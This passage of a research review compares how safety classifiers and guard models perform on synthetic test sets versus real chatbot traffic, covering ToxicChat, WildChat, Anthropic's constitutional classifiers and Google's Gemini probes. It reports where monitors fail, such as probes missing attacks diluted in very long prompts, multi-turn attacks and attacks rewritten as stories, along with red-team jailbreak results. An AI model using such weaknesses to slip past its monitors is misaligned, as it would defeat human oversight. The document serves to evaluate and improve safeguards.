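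Young suggests that the models may have trained on the public prompts, a problem known as contamination, but says the experiment can't prove it. The results count against contamination as a general explanation, because the models still did badly on some public prompts. Across all ten models, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, depending on the category, but about 55% on two public collections of jailbreaks.

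For Qwen3Guard, contamination would also have to be extensive. If the model caught every public prompt it had memorised and caught the others at the same rate as new ones, it would need to have memorised about 85% of the harmful public prompts to reach a recall of 90%. Overlap on that scale does happen. Górski and colleagues found 899 of the 900 items of PL-Guard, a Polish benchmark, in their own training data and stopped using the benchmark as a test. But nobody has shown such an overlap between these prompts and Qwen3Guard's training data.

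The new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. More than half present a request as business or research, such as a question about how a company detects tampering with its equipment. Others ask for a refund after the deadline because a grandmother has died. Many guard models have no rule against that, so allowing it may be correct. Ten prompts are "boundary cases", including a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. Nearly all the errors on these ten count as harmful prompts that a guard wrongly allowed, although the answer to the chemicals question would appear in a safety leaflet. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but this doesn't show that the guards' developers would label the prompts the same way.

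Young also wrote the new prompts in styles expected to get past the guards, so they are harder by design. A fairer test of contamination would use new prompts as blunt as JailbreakBench's. If Qwen3Guard still caught about 90% of those, the framing or the labels would explain the drop. If it caught a third, contamination would be the better explanation.

### Copied test items and mismatched tasks

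In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector with ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector of prompt injections. ProtectAI's F1 was 1.000 on 50 examples written by a language model, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, the 200 requests in JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues see this as evidence of memorisation, because the 50 examples overlap with public data.

A mismatch of task explains the zero at least as well as memorisation does. ProtectAI's detector is designed to detect attempts to override an AI system's instructions, whereas JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, half of them harmful. A request for a phishing email, for example, is harmful but contains no such attempt. The detector flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Fomin's results for the same detector fit this explanation, with a recall of 0% on plain harmful requests,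 73.6% on jailbreaks and 100% on password extraction. Those datasets are public too, so memorisation may have contributed to the two high figures.

ProtectAI's F1 of zero also overstates its failure. Its AUC was 0.600, a little better than chance. A lower threshold would have raised its F1 without making it a better detector, because flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. GuardNet's F1 fell from 0.92 on the model-written examples to 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors, where it flagged 53% of the harmless requests and scored only slightly better than flagging everything. The two tests differ in task as well as in writer, so we can't conclude from this drop that the model-written test was too easy.

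*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* measured the effect of contamination by searching its training data for test items. In the attack portion of the S-Eval benchmark, 10% of the items overlapped with the training data, all in a single category where the model's recall was 99.6%. Removing that category lowered overall recall from 0.806 to 0.784. Contamination may not explain all of this small drop, because the category covered one type of attack, which may have been easy anyway. On another benchmark, Aegis 2.0, removing 199 exact copies changed F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230.

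Such checks can miss much of the overlap. The search compared strings of words within one language, so it couldn't find translated items. It found that 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection set overlapped with the training data, but only 0.07% of its English translation. The model caught all but 4 of the 4,417 Russian attacks, so removing copies could hardly change its recall. The developers warn against treating that recall as evidence of how the model would do on new attacks. Removing copies also leaves other items from the same source, so the test still has the weaknesses that Fomin found in same-source tests.

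People who compare published scores need to know about any overlap between training and test data. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the documentation for a library of safety classifiers, describes a registry that marks a score as contaminated if the classifier trained on the dataset used to test it. Its example is a detector from the company deepset, scored on deepset's own dataset. The registry ranks two scores together only if they use the same dataset version, label mapping, metric and rule for setting the threshold.

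For HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a new kind of message affected the scores far more than copied items did. Its developers tested the final model once on 156 Russian conversations they had held back. Recall on the requests was 91%, in line with earlier tests. But the model flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies, a false positive rate of 56%, compared with 4% on the Russian set used during development. The held-back replies continue a role-play that a jailbreak had started, and the developers suggest that this unusual style caused the false alarms. With only 71 replies, the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 67%, but even 45% is at least ten times the rate on the development set.

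## How do real users' messages differ from the test data?

For an operator, the most important unseen source of messages is its own users. Companies rarely publish their logs, so outside researchers rely mainly on LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and ToxicChat, three public collections of messages that people typed to chatbots. All three come from free research demos.

### Three collections

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* between April and August 2023, from a website where anyone could try 25 language models, or compare two side by side, without registering. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the conversations. Zheng and colleagues describe most of the site's users as hobbyists and researchers, and found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in bulk. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational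 Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe the models with adversarial and explicit prompts early on.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. The first release of the resulting dataset, *WildChat*, has 1.04 million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses, dated April 2023 to May 2024. The researchers think that most users had links to the IT community, and that anonymity may have attracted people with requests they wouldn't make from a registered account. Of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual.

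Neither collection gives a firm figure for how common harmful messages are. In WildChat, OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of user messages and another detector, Detoxify, flagged 8.12%. Both flagged the same 3.73%, and at least one flagged 10.46%.

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled the opening messages that people sent to the Vicuna chatbot's demo over two weeks in spring 2023, excluding messages that were not in English or had fewer than three words. The researchers counted 4,668 messages as harmless because Google's Perspective tool gave them very low toxicity scores. In a trial, this step missed 1 of 48 toxic messages. Four researchers labelled the other messages by hand. Of the 10,166 prompts in the final dataset, 7.1% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreaks.

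No collection of real users' messages can represent every product. Even the two large ones differ in content. *WildVis* (2024) reports a cluster of requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected conversations with AI search tools, gives an average prompt length of 57.1 for its own data and 594.9 for WildChat. WildChat's messages are real, but they would be the wrong kind for testing a search assistant's classifier.

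### How the classifiers of 2023 did on ToxicChat

The moderation tools of the time missed most of ToxicChat's toxic prompts. OpenAI's tool had 84.3% precision but 11.7% recall, and Perspective's recall was 2.7%. HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, caught 77.3%, but its precision of 6.3% was below the share of toxic prompts in the dataset. The low recall of OpenAI's tool suggests that its 5% figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M is too low, although the tool and ToxicChat's annotators may have followed different rules.

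Lin and colleagues then trained the same small model, RoBERTa, on several datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled for hate speech | 22.6% | 15.9% | 18.6% |
| Jigsaw, online comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4% |
| ToxiGen, written by GPT-3 | 20.4% | 61.3% | 30.5% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, sentences from the web | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
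| ConvAbuse, exchanges with older chatbots | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6% |
| ToxicChat's own training half | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% |

The version trained on model-written text did slightly better than the ones trained on tweets and comments, and much worse than the one trained on older chatbot exchanges. It caught 80% of the jailbreaks, but about four in five of its flags were false alarms. The datasets differ in topic and labelling, not only in who wrote them, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of synthetic text. It shows that human-written training data from the wrong setting can transfer just as badly.

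### Current guard models on real and synthetic prompts

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares current guard models on 5,083 prompts from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest, a hand-written test of excessive caution. The headline score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three datasets, so ToxicChat, the only set of real users' prompts, counts for a third of it. NVIDIA, which makes several of the models tested, was a partner in the comparison, but Artificial Analysis states that it conducted the analysis independently.

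Separate scores on each dataset show how much the datasets differ. WildGuardTest, the WildGuard team's test set, is largely synthetic, and Artificial Analysis lists it as a mix of synthetic and human-written text. *RealGuard* (2026), which presents a new guard model, reports F1 scores on both datasets.

| Guard model | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| CoLaGuard-8B | 89.9 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 89.7 | 68.5 |
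| GuardReasoner-8B | 89.1 | 78.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.5 | 76.9 |
| RealGuard-8B | 88.3 | 81.2 |
| WildGuard | 88.0 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose mode | 86.6 | 82.7 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 85.3 | 79.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 74.1 | 51.2 |

Every model scored lower on ToxicChat than on WildGuardTest, and the models ranked differently. Across all 16 models, including other sizes of the ones shown, Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 0.14 with Qwen3Guard in strict mode and 0.24 in loose mode. Without the two Llama Guards, which came last on both sets, the correlation is slightly negative. Some of the reordering is probably due to chance, because the other 14 models are within five points of each other on WildGuardTest.

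The lower share of harmful prompts in ToxicChat could explain much of the drop. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) counts 341 harmful prompts among WildGuardTest's 796 adversarial prompts (43%) and 362 among the 5,083 prompts in ToxicChat's test half (7.1%). The RealGuard team used only 2,853 of those 5,083. If they kept all 362 harmful prompts, the share in their set is 12.7%.

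Suppose one guard has a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 4.5%, while another has 93% and 12%. At a prevalence of 43%, both have an F1 of 89%. At a prevalence of 12.7%, their F1 scores fall to 79% and 67%, close to the actual ToxicChat scores. The difference in prevalence alone could therefore have lowered the scores and changed the guards' ranking.

Scores also depend on label policy. Switching Qwen3Guard-8B from strict to loose mode, which only changes how it counts borderline text, raises its ToxicChat score by 14 points and lowers its WildGuardTest score by 3. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 guards on ToxicChat prompts, and the 4B version of Qwen3Guard had the largest area under the precision-recall curve, at 90.5 out of 100. Yet its F1 at the standard threshold was 69.0, while the paper's own LLaDA-Guard had a smaller area (84.5) and a higher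 F1 (77.6). So Qwen3Guard can distinguish toxic prompts from harmless ones in real traffic, but its strict-mode cutoff differs from that of ToxicChat's annotators. Llama Guard 4 had an area of 56.0, so changing its threshold would help much less.

ToxicChat's labels build on research into offensive language, whereas many guard models are designed to detect requests for dangerous help. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) makes this distinction explicitly. An insult aimed at the chatbot asks for nothing harmful, so HaloGuard is meant to let it pass. Its developers also reviewed 1,420 of their models' errors on English benchmarks. By their own policy, 77% of the apparent misses were harmless messages that the benchmark had labelled harmful, such as "Tell me a joke about men". Only 3% of the apparent false alarms were labelling errors. The developers had an interest in the outcome, but examples like the joke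 request do show that the benchmarks and HaloGuard define harm differently.

The policy an evaluator supplies may affect scores even more. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a ToxicChat F1 of 72.9 for ShieldGemma 27B, while Lek and colleagues report 30.2. ShieldGemma judges text against a policy written by whoever runs it, so differences in the policy or the threshold probably account for most of this gap.

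The lower scores on ToxicChat don't by themselves show that real prompts are harder, and the change in the guards' ranking doesn't show that model-written prompts are a poor way to rank them. To test either claim, researchers would need to label both sets of prompts under one policy and compare the guards' recall at the same false positive rate.

### Length, number of turns and language

Real prompts are longer than some synthetic ones and shorter than others. Zhao and colleagues report that real users' prompts average 296 tokens in WildChat and 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with 20 in Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions. The standard deviation is 1,609 tokens for WildChat and 15 for Alpaca, so WildChat's average depends heavily on some very long messages. A test that uses only Alpaca-style prompts doesn't measure whether a classifier can find one harmful sentence in a long pasted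 document.

When a model plays a user in a conversation, it usually writes more than a real user would. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a user spent at least four messages on one task. They had models pursue the same tasks with the same chatbot. They told the models in the table to act as "a human user", except for UserLM, which its developers had trained on WildChat to write users' messages.

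| Who wrote the user's messages | Messages per conversation | Words per conversation | Grammar-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.0 | 150 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.0 | 418 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3 | 309 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 659 | 9.9 |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 10.8 |

GPT-5.2 made errors at close to the same rate as real users, so clean grammar no longer reliably identifies model-written text. The rule-based checker counted errors without comparing their kinds, and GPT-5.2 may make different kinds than real users do. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a detailed character suited to the task, it wrote 2,102 words per conversation. UserLM was closest to real users on the three measures combined, but its vocabulary was much less varied than theirs.

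Simulated conversations can still help a team compare versions of a product. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of a customer-service chatbot at the Brazilian bank Nubank. A language model scored both sets, and the versions' scores on the two sets were highly correlated, although four versions are too few to be conclusive.

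Test sets also leave out most languages. English makes up 53% of the messages in WildChat, followed by Chinese with 13% and Russian with 12%. WildGuardTest is in English, and so is more than 99% of ToxicChat, because its creators filtered out other languages. An English test can't reveal failures in other languages. For example, HaloGuard's smaller model flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian languages, compared with 16.2% in a group of mostly European ones. WildChat users also switch language within a message, for example by asking in Chinese how to write a paper's "introduction". Zhao and colleagues call this common but give no rate.

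### Missing context and indirect requests

Real users often leave out what they want. One WildChat message reads "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975", without a question. Zhao and colleagues observe that such prompts often take several exchanges to resolve, but they didn't count how many prompts were like this. Liu and colleagues found that simulated users volunteer more about their relationships, past actions and plans than real users do.

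*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) measures the overall difference. One model reconstructed 998 real WildChat messages, and another scored both versions on how much they resembled a user's writing. Real messages averaged 4.07 and reconstructions 2.94. The largest gap was in "information pacing", roughly how a user spreads details over a conversation. However, the scores are a model's judgments, and the real message won only 63% of the direct comparisons, with another 25% tied.

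A safety classifier can't judge some messages without the earlier conversation, such as "and how many would be too many" after a question about sleeping pills. ToxicChat contains real users' text, but only their opening messages, so it doesn't measure how well a classifier handles such follow-ups.

The available figures on indirect intent cover only deliberate jailbreaks. RealGuard classes 796 of WildGuardTest's 1,725 items (46%) as adversarial, compared with 1.75% of all ToxicChat prompts. A guard's score on WildGuardTest therefore depends far more on how it handles jailbreaks than its score on ToxicChat does. Neither figure includes messages that hide a harmful purpose behind an ordinary-sounding question, and none of the three collections labels such messages.

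Real jailbreaks are also repetitive. Zhao and colleagues found one prompt, "Narotica", 3,903 times in WildChat, sent by only 211 users, and many of the jailbreaks were exact copies of text circulating online. A generator that writes thousands of different jailbreaks covers more of what attackers might try, but it doesn't reproduce this repetition.

None of the three collections reports the share of harmless messages on sensitive topics, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. ToxicChat labels only toxicity and jailbreaking, and the other two rely on automatic moderation scores. Developers therefore have to choose this share themselves. In HaloGuard 1.0's English training data, 47% of the examples are harmless messages close to a policy's boundary, but no public figure for real traffic exists for comparison. The studies of length, errors and disclosure also don't report results separately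 for harmful messages, so the differences they found may not apply to those messages.

### Old logs and familiar prompts

ToxicChat's prompts are more than three and a half years old, and both chatbots and the way people use them have changed since then. In WildChat, the share of toxic replies fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update of OpenAI's models. Replies logged before that drop are a poor test of a guard that screens a newer chatbot's output.

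A later version of WildChat covers March 2023 to July 2025, but the newer entries aren't always better. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots develops, found huge spikes late in that period and much activity that wasn't conversation, and used only the conversations from before September 2024.

Several guard models were also trained on these collections. HaloGuard 1.0's training data includes 5,082 prompts from ToxicChat's training half and 5,603 WildChat messages. GuardReasoner and RealGuard were trained on ToxicChat's training half too. Lin and colleagues' experiment suggests that this can raise scores on ToxicChat, since training on that half gave an F1 20 points higher than training on any other single dataset. HaloGuard 1.0's larger model has the highest F1 on ToxicChat in its developers' comparison, at 84.5. Most of the other models' training data is different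 or unpublished, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from training on messages from the same source.

Guards that trained on ToxicChat's training half are tested on real messages, but not on messages from a new source. Lin and colleagues split the prompts at random, so both halves come from the same demo and the same two weeks. LLaDA-Guard's F1 of 77.6 on ToxicChat is a better test of how a guard handles a new source, because it trained only on WildGuard and Aegis data.

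## What happened when such classifiers met production traffic?

Anthropic and Google have both published detailed accounts of classifiers they built for their own products, with some tests on real traffic.

### How Anthropic made its training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. The developers start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include acquiring and producing restricted chemicals, while the allowed ones include common medicines, the chemistry of cooking and school laboratory work.

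A language model without safety training then writes requests on every topic in the list, along with harmful and harmless replies. A second model removes any accidental refusals. Next, the pipeline paraphrases and translates the examples and combines them with known kinds of jailbreak.

The developers also add a pool of ordinary harmless messages and replies to reduce false alarms. Anthropic collected this pool from outside contractors, not from Claude's users, and the first version used datasets made for preference modelling, which is training a model to predict which of two replies people prefer. Traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, was therefore a new source of data for the classifiers.

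### From 44% of traffic to 0.38%

The first prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to their decision to design the classifiers and set the thresholds to withstand jailbreaks, even if that meant a high false positive rate. About 183 active participants, offered rewards of up to $15,000, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a model guarded by the prototype. None of them found the universal jailbreak they were looking for, one that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field.

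The prototype's 44% refusal rate on real traffic depends on its threshold as well as its training data, and a higher threshold would have lowered it. To measure how badly synthetic training data transfers to real traffic, we would also need the prototype's false positive rate on synthetic harmless messages at the same threshold.

Anthropic's later systems still learned from synthetic data but refused far less traffic. The developers expanded the list of harmless topics, generated more examples, added more kinds of rewording and reset the thresholds. An improved system that enforced the prototype's policy refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. Another system, whose policy covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Because the policies differ, we can't conclude from these figures that the second system was more accurate.

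The 0.38% is the increase in the share of conversations refused, compared with the same Claude model without classifiers. It was measured on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, so it amounts to about 19 more refusals. If we treat those 19 as a simple count, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.24% to 0.59%.

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers with and without the synthetic harmless examples, keeping the ordinary harmless messages in both cases, and compared how well they caught jailbreaks under the same limits on false positives. Including the synthetic harmless examples improved robustness by more than 40%. The classifiers evidently didn't learn where the policy's boundary lies from the ordinary messages alone. In early experiments, the developers could also reduce false positives by finding harmless topics that a classifier refused too often, adding them to the list and retraining.

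A model used to generate attacks for training also produced supposedly harmless requests, some so close to the forbidden topics that they made the labels unreliable. The developers left this data out of the chemical weapons system.

### Chemistry questions

The 0.38% is an average over all topics, and the classifiers made mistakes much more often on chemistry. Their false positive rate was 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers were not capable enough to classify complex technical text correctly. In their experiments, larger classifiers generally had lower false positive rates at the same level of robustness.

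Exam questions aren't typical of what users send, so the researchers also selected 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals they caused on general Claude.ai traffic. Some of the blocks may have been correct, because a language model had selected the conversations by topic and wasn't told to check whether they were harmless.

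The increase in refusals therefore depends on what a product's users talk about. If 5% of a product's conversations were about chemistry and the classifiers blocked 3.4% of those, chemistry alone would add 0.17 percentage points to the refusal rate. For a chemistry tutoring service, the increase would be about 3.4 points, and possibly more if its students were advanced.

### Setting the threshold on a public log

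Anthropic chose its thresholds with the help of WildChat, a public log of conversations. In the simplest version of this method, a developer runs the classifier on the log and picks the threshold that flags a chosen share of conversations. To flag 0.1% of 100,000 conversations, the developer sets the threshold just below the 100th-highest score. The method requires no labels as long as almost every conversation is harmless under the policy. That assumption is reasonable for a rare category such as weapons of mass destruction, but not for a common one such as sexual content.

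For the chemical weapons system, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the classifiers that read users' messages and Claude's replies. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while raising the false positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, keeping it at or below 5% on single-turn ones, and raising it by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals.

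*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper compares four systems. The first follows the old design, with one classifier for the user's message and another for the reply. The second has a single "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the message that prompted it. In the third, a small classifier saves computation by passing only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The final system uses a probe for that screening, then combines the probe's score with a larger classifier's.

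The table gives each system's refusal rate on production traffic and the results of separate attacks by paid testers. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Testers' queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
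| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the old design refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. The WildChat rate was therefore about 1.4 times the production refusal rate for the old design and 2.6 times for the exchange classifier. That is fairly close for a public log from a different service, and the error was on the safer side for users because they were refused less often than expected.

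Two systems that flagged the same share of WildChat differed almost twofold in the share of production traffic they flagged. Some of the difference may come from the traffic, because the old design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the testers' attacks and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. When Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with separate classifiers at thresholds that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more of the harmless scientific requests. A threshold set on a public log is a reasonable starting point, but the operator still has to check it on its own traffic, and separately for sensitive topics.

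The final system's rate comes from a shadow deployment on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the operator recorded the system's decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. A shadow deployment lets a company discover a problem like the prototype's 44% without refusing anyone, but it can't show how people respond to a refusal, for example by rewording the request and trying again.

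Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the earlier system's 0.38%. Their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of that difference. The two papers' systems also enforce different policies, and the 0.38% came from a much smaller sample.

### Why a low flag rate doesn't show that a classifier catches harm

The share of traffic that a classifier flags depends on both recall and the false positive rate:

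flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR

When the prevalence π is tiny, recall has almost no effect on the flag rate. Suppose that 20 of a million conversations are harmful. One classifier catches 19 of them and flags 481 harmless conversations. Another catches 2 and flags 498 harmless ones. Both flag 500 conversations, or 0.05%, even though the first has 95% recall and the second 10%. A low flag rate also doesn't show that a classifier catches harmful conversations, since one that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero.

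The flag rate limits the number of false alarms. If a system flags 0.05% of traffic and nearly all the traffic is harmless, its false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. Anthropic's figures are therefore good evidence that a classifier trained on synthetic data can cause little disruption to ordinary users, at least when the developer sets the threshold using real conversations. The flag rate limits recall only when harmful messages are more common than flags. If 0.1% of messages were harmful, a system that flagged 0.05% would miss at least half of them.

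Anthropic's evidence about misses comes from deliberate attacks. The chemical weapons system blocked about 95% of the jailbreaks in a test set, compared with 14% for Claude alone. The developers had built those jailbreaks by combining known techniques around ten questions, so the 95%, unlike the 0.38%, was not measured on real traffic. The human testers in the 2025 paper attacked the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, not the chemical weapons system. The system that refused 1.74% did well when a sample of their prompts was replayed against it, but people who could see its responses might have found new ways past it.

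The 2026 paper improves on this because it reports both human attacks and production refusals for the same designs. The final system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities per query, but testers found only one. If it had been as vulnerable as the old design, they would have found an average of about 3.7 in 198,000 queries, and there would have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the rewards and some of the questions between tests, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

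Estimating the classifier's recall on harmful messages from real users requires searching the traffic it let through for harmful messages. Even a precise vulnerability rate would not measure that recall.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting to a limited set of test cases. They recommend that people also attack the classifiers regularly, and they suggest training data that better represents production traffic as a future improvement.

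### Google's probes and very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in its Gemini products. The paper's error rates come from test sets that the researchers assembled beforehand, and only some of the text in them came from users.

| Kind of prompt | Harmless examples | Attacks |
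|---|---|---|
| Short | Coding requests from a Google product; security questions curated by experts | Requests curated by experts |
| Several turns | Synthetic conversations | Synthetic conversations |
| Very long | Real coding requests, with public code added | Expert-curated requests, with public code added |
| Jailbreaks | None | Expert-curated requests, altered automatically or rewritten by a model |

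The training set had only 3,175 examples. Its short harmless examples included real traffic from a different Google product, so the test on short coding requests is close to a test on data from an unseen source. Only 41 training examples were multi-turn attacks, and none were very long, because a probe processes the activations for every token and those for a long prompt don't fit in memory.

Leaving out long prompts caused the largest failure. The table compares four probes. "Attention" and "highest token" are two ways a probe can combine the evidence from individual tokens into one score.

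| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest token | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Short windows (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

An attention probe calculates a weighted average over all the tokens, giving more weight to those it has learned to treat as important. With a_j for the weight of token j and v_j for its harm score,

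score = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens, each with a harm score of 5 and 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Ordinary tokens have a harm score of −3, and the probe flags prompts that score above 0. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the request has 99% of the total weight and the prompt scores 4.9. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the request has about 5% of the weight, so the score falls to −2.6 and the probe misses the attack.

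The redesign that uses the highest token score avoids this dilution, because harmless tokens can't lower the maximum. But a longer prompt has more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.05% of the time at 500 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000 tokens.

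The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single odd token while still letting a short harmful passage stand out. The old attention design worked about as well once its training data included long prompts, but training then cost 22 times as much.

These results show how length affects the probes, but not how often the probes would fail on users' own long prompts, because the researchers assembled the long test prompts artificially. They took a short request, had Gemini suggest public code repositories on related subjects, and added the code until the prompt was close to Gemini's length limit. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A real user's long prompt might contain a company's own code or a long working session in which the requests and the material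 depend on each other. It would also usually be shorter, which should reduce both kinds of error.

The probes failed on long prompts because their training set lacked that kind of prompt, which can happen whoever writes the examples. The failure therefore isn't evidence against machine-written training data either. Experts had curated the short attacks in the training set, and many of the harmless examples were real traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which worked from a written prompt and hadn't trained on this data, also missed more of the long attacks (55.41%) than the short ones (11.37%).

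The selected probe still had other weaknesses. It missed 26.25% of the synthetic attacks spread over several turns and 42.46% of the attacks that a model had rewritten as stories. Its false positive rate on the short coding requests from real users was about 0.7%.

These rates also depend on how Google weighed the two kinds of error. Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. In an earlier version, false alarms counted 50 times as much. With that weighting, the selected probe design flagged 0.21% of the short coding requests but missed 16.71% of the short attacks, about twice as many as with the tenfold weighting. The researchers chose the thresholds without using any long prompts, so the 82.14% in the table is partly due to a threshold that was wrong for long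 prompts. They also caution that many of their results have large error bars.

### Simulated tools and deployment data

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a command line, create a further problem for synthetic data, because the data must include the tools' output as well as the user's messages. A developer can get realistic output by running the tools in an isolated computing environment, which takes work to set up, or have a language model invent the output. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested whether invented output is good enough to train a probe.

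The researchers, from the company Reflection AI, built the probe for their own model, Beam. A model divided each conversation into passages and labelled each one as harmful or harmless. The main score is a version of AUC that considers only false positive rates of up to 10%, since an operator wouldn't accept more. As with ordinary AUC, 0.5 is chance. For a score p, the average recall over that range is

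average recall = 0.95 × (2p − 1) + 0.05

The table gives both figures. Each pair of rows uses the same test conversations.

| Training data | Test data | Score | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools actually run | Tools actually run | 0.903 | 82% |
| Simulated tools | Tools actually run | 0.892 | 79% |
| Conversations with Beam | Conversations with Beam | 0.926 | 86% |
| Conversations with DeepSeek V4.1 | Conversations with Beam | 0.897 | 80% |
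| Synthetic, deployment and vendor data | Deployment and vendor data | 0.836 | 69% |
| Synthetic data only | Deployment and vendor data | 0.698 | 43% |

Simulating the tools led to a drop of only about 0.01, which could be due to chance, and training on real tool output gave no advantage on simulated conversations. Changing the model that had taken part in the training conversations led to a larger drop, 0.029. In both comparisons, though, all the data came from the same pipeline, with the same kinds of goals and attack methods. A developer who checked only these results might conclude that synthetic training data was nearly as good as real data.

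In the last two rows, by contrast, scores on the synthetic test gave almost no indication of how much training on other data would help. The probe trained only on synthetic conversations had an average recall of 88% on new conversations from the same pipeline, but 43% on conversations from deployment and two outside vendors. Replacing part of the synthetic training data with deployment and vendor data, while keeping the number of labelled passages about the same, raised average recall on the deployment and vendor conversations to 69%. Average recall on the synthetic test fell by only about one point.

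This is the most direct evidence from a company's own deployment data that training only on synthetic conversations can leave a large performance gap, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text. The deployment and vendor conversations may involve different tasks from the synthetic ones, and the improved probe had an advantage because it had trained on the same sources as the test. Even with that advantage, its average recall was 18 points lower on deployment and vendor data than on synthetic data, so the synthetic test was also easier.

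Alfano and colleagues trained their final probe on all the available data and set its threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of harmless conversations in a mixed validation set.

| Test conversations | Harmful ones caught | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 92.1% | 0.21% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 1.32% |

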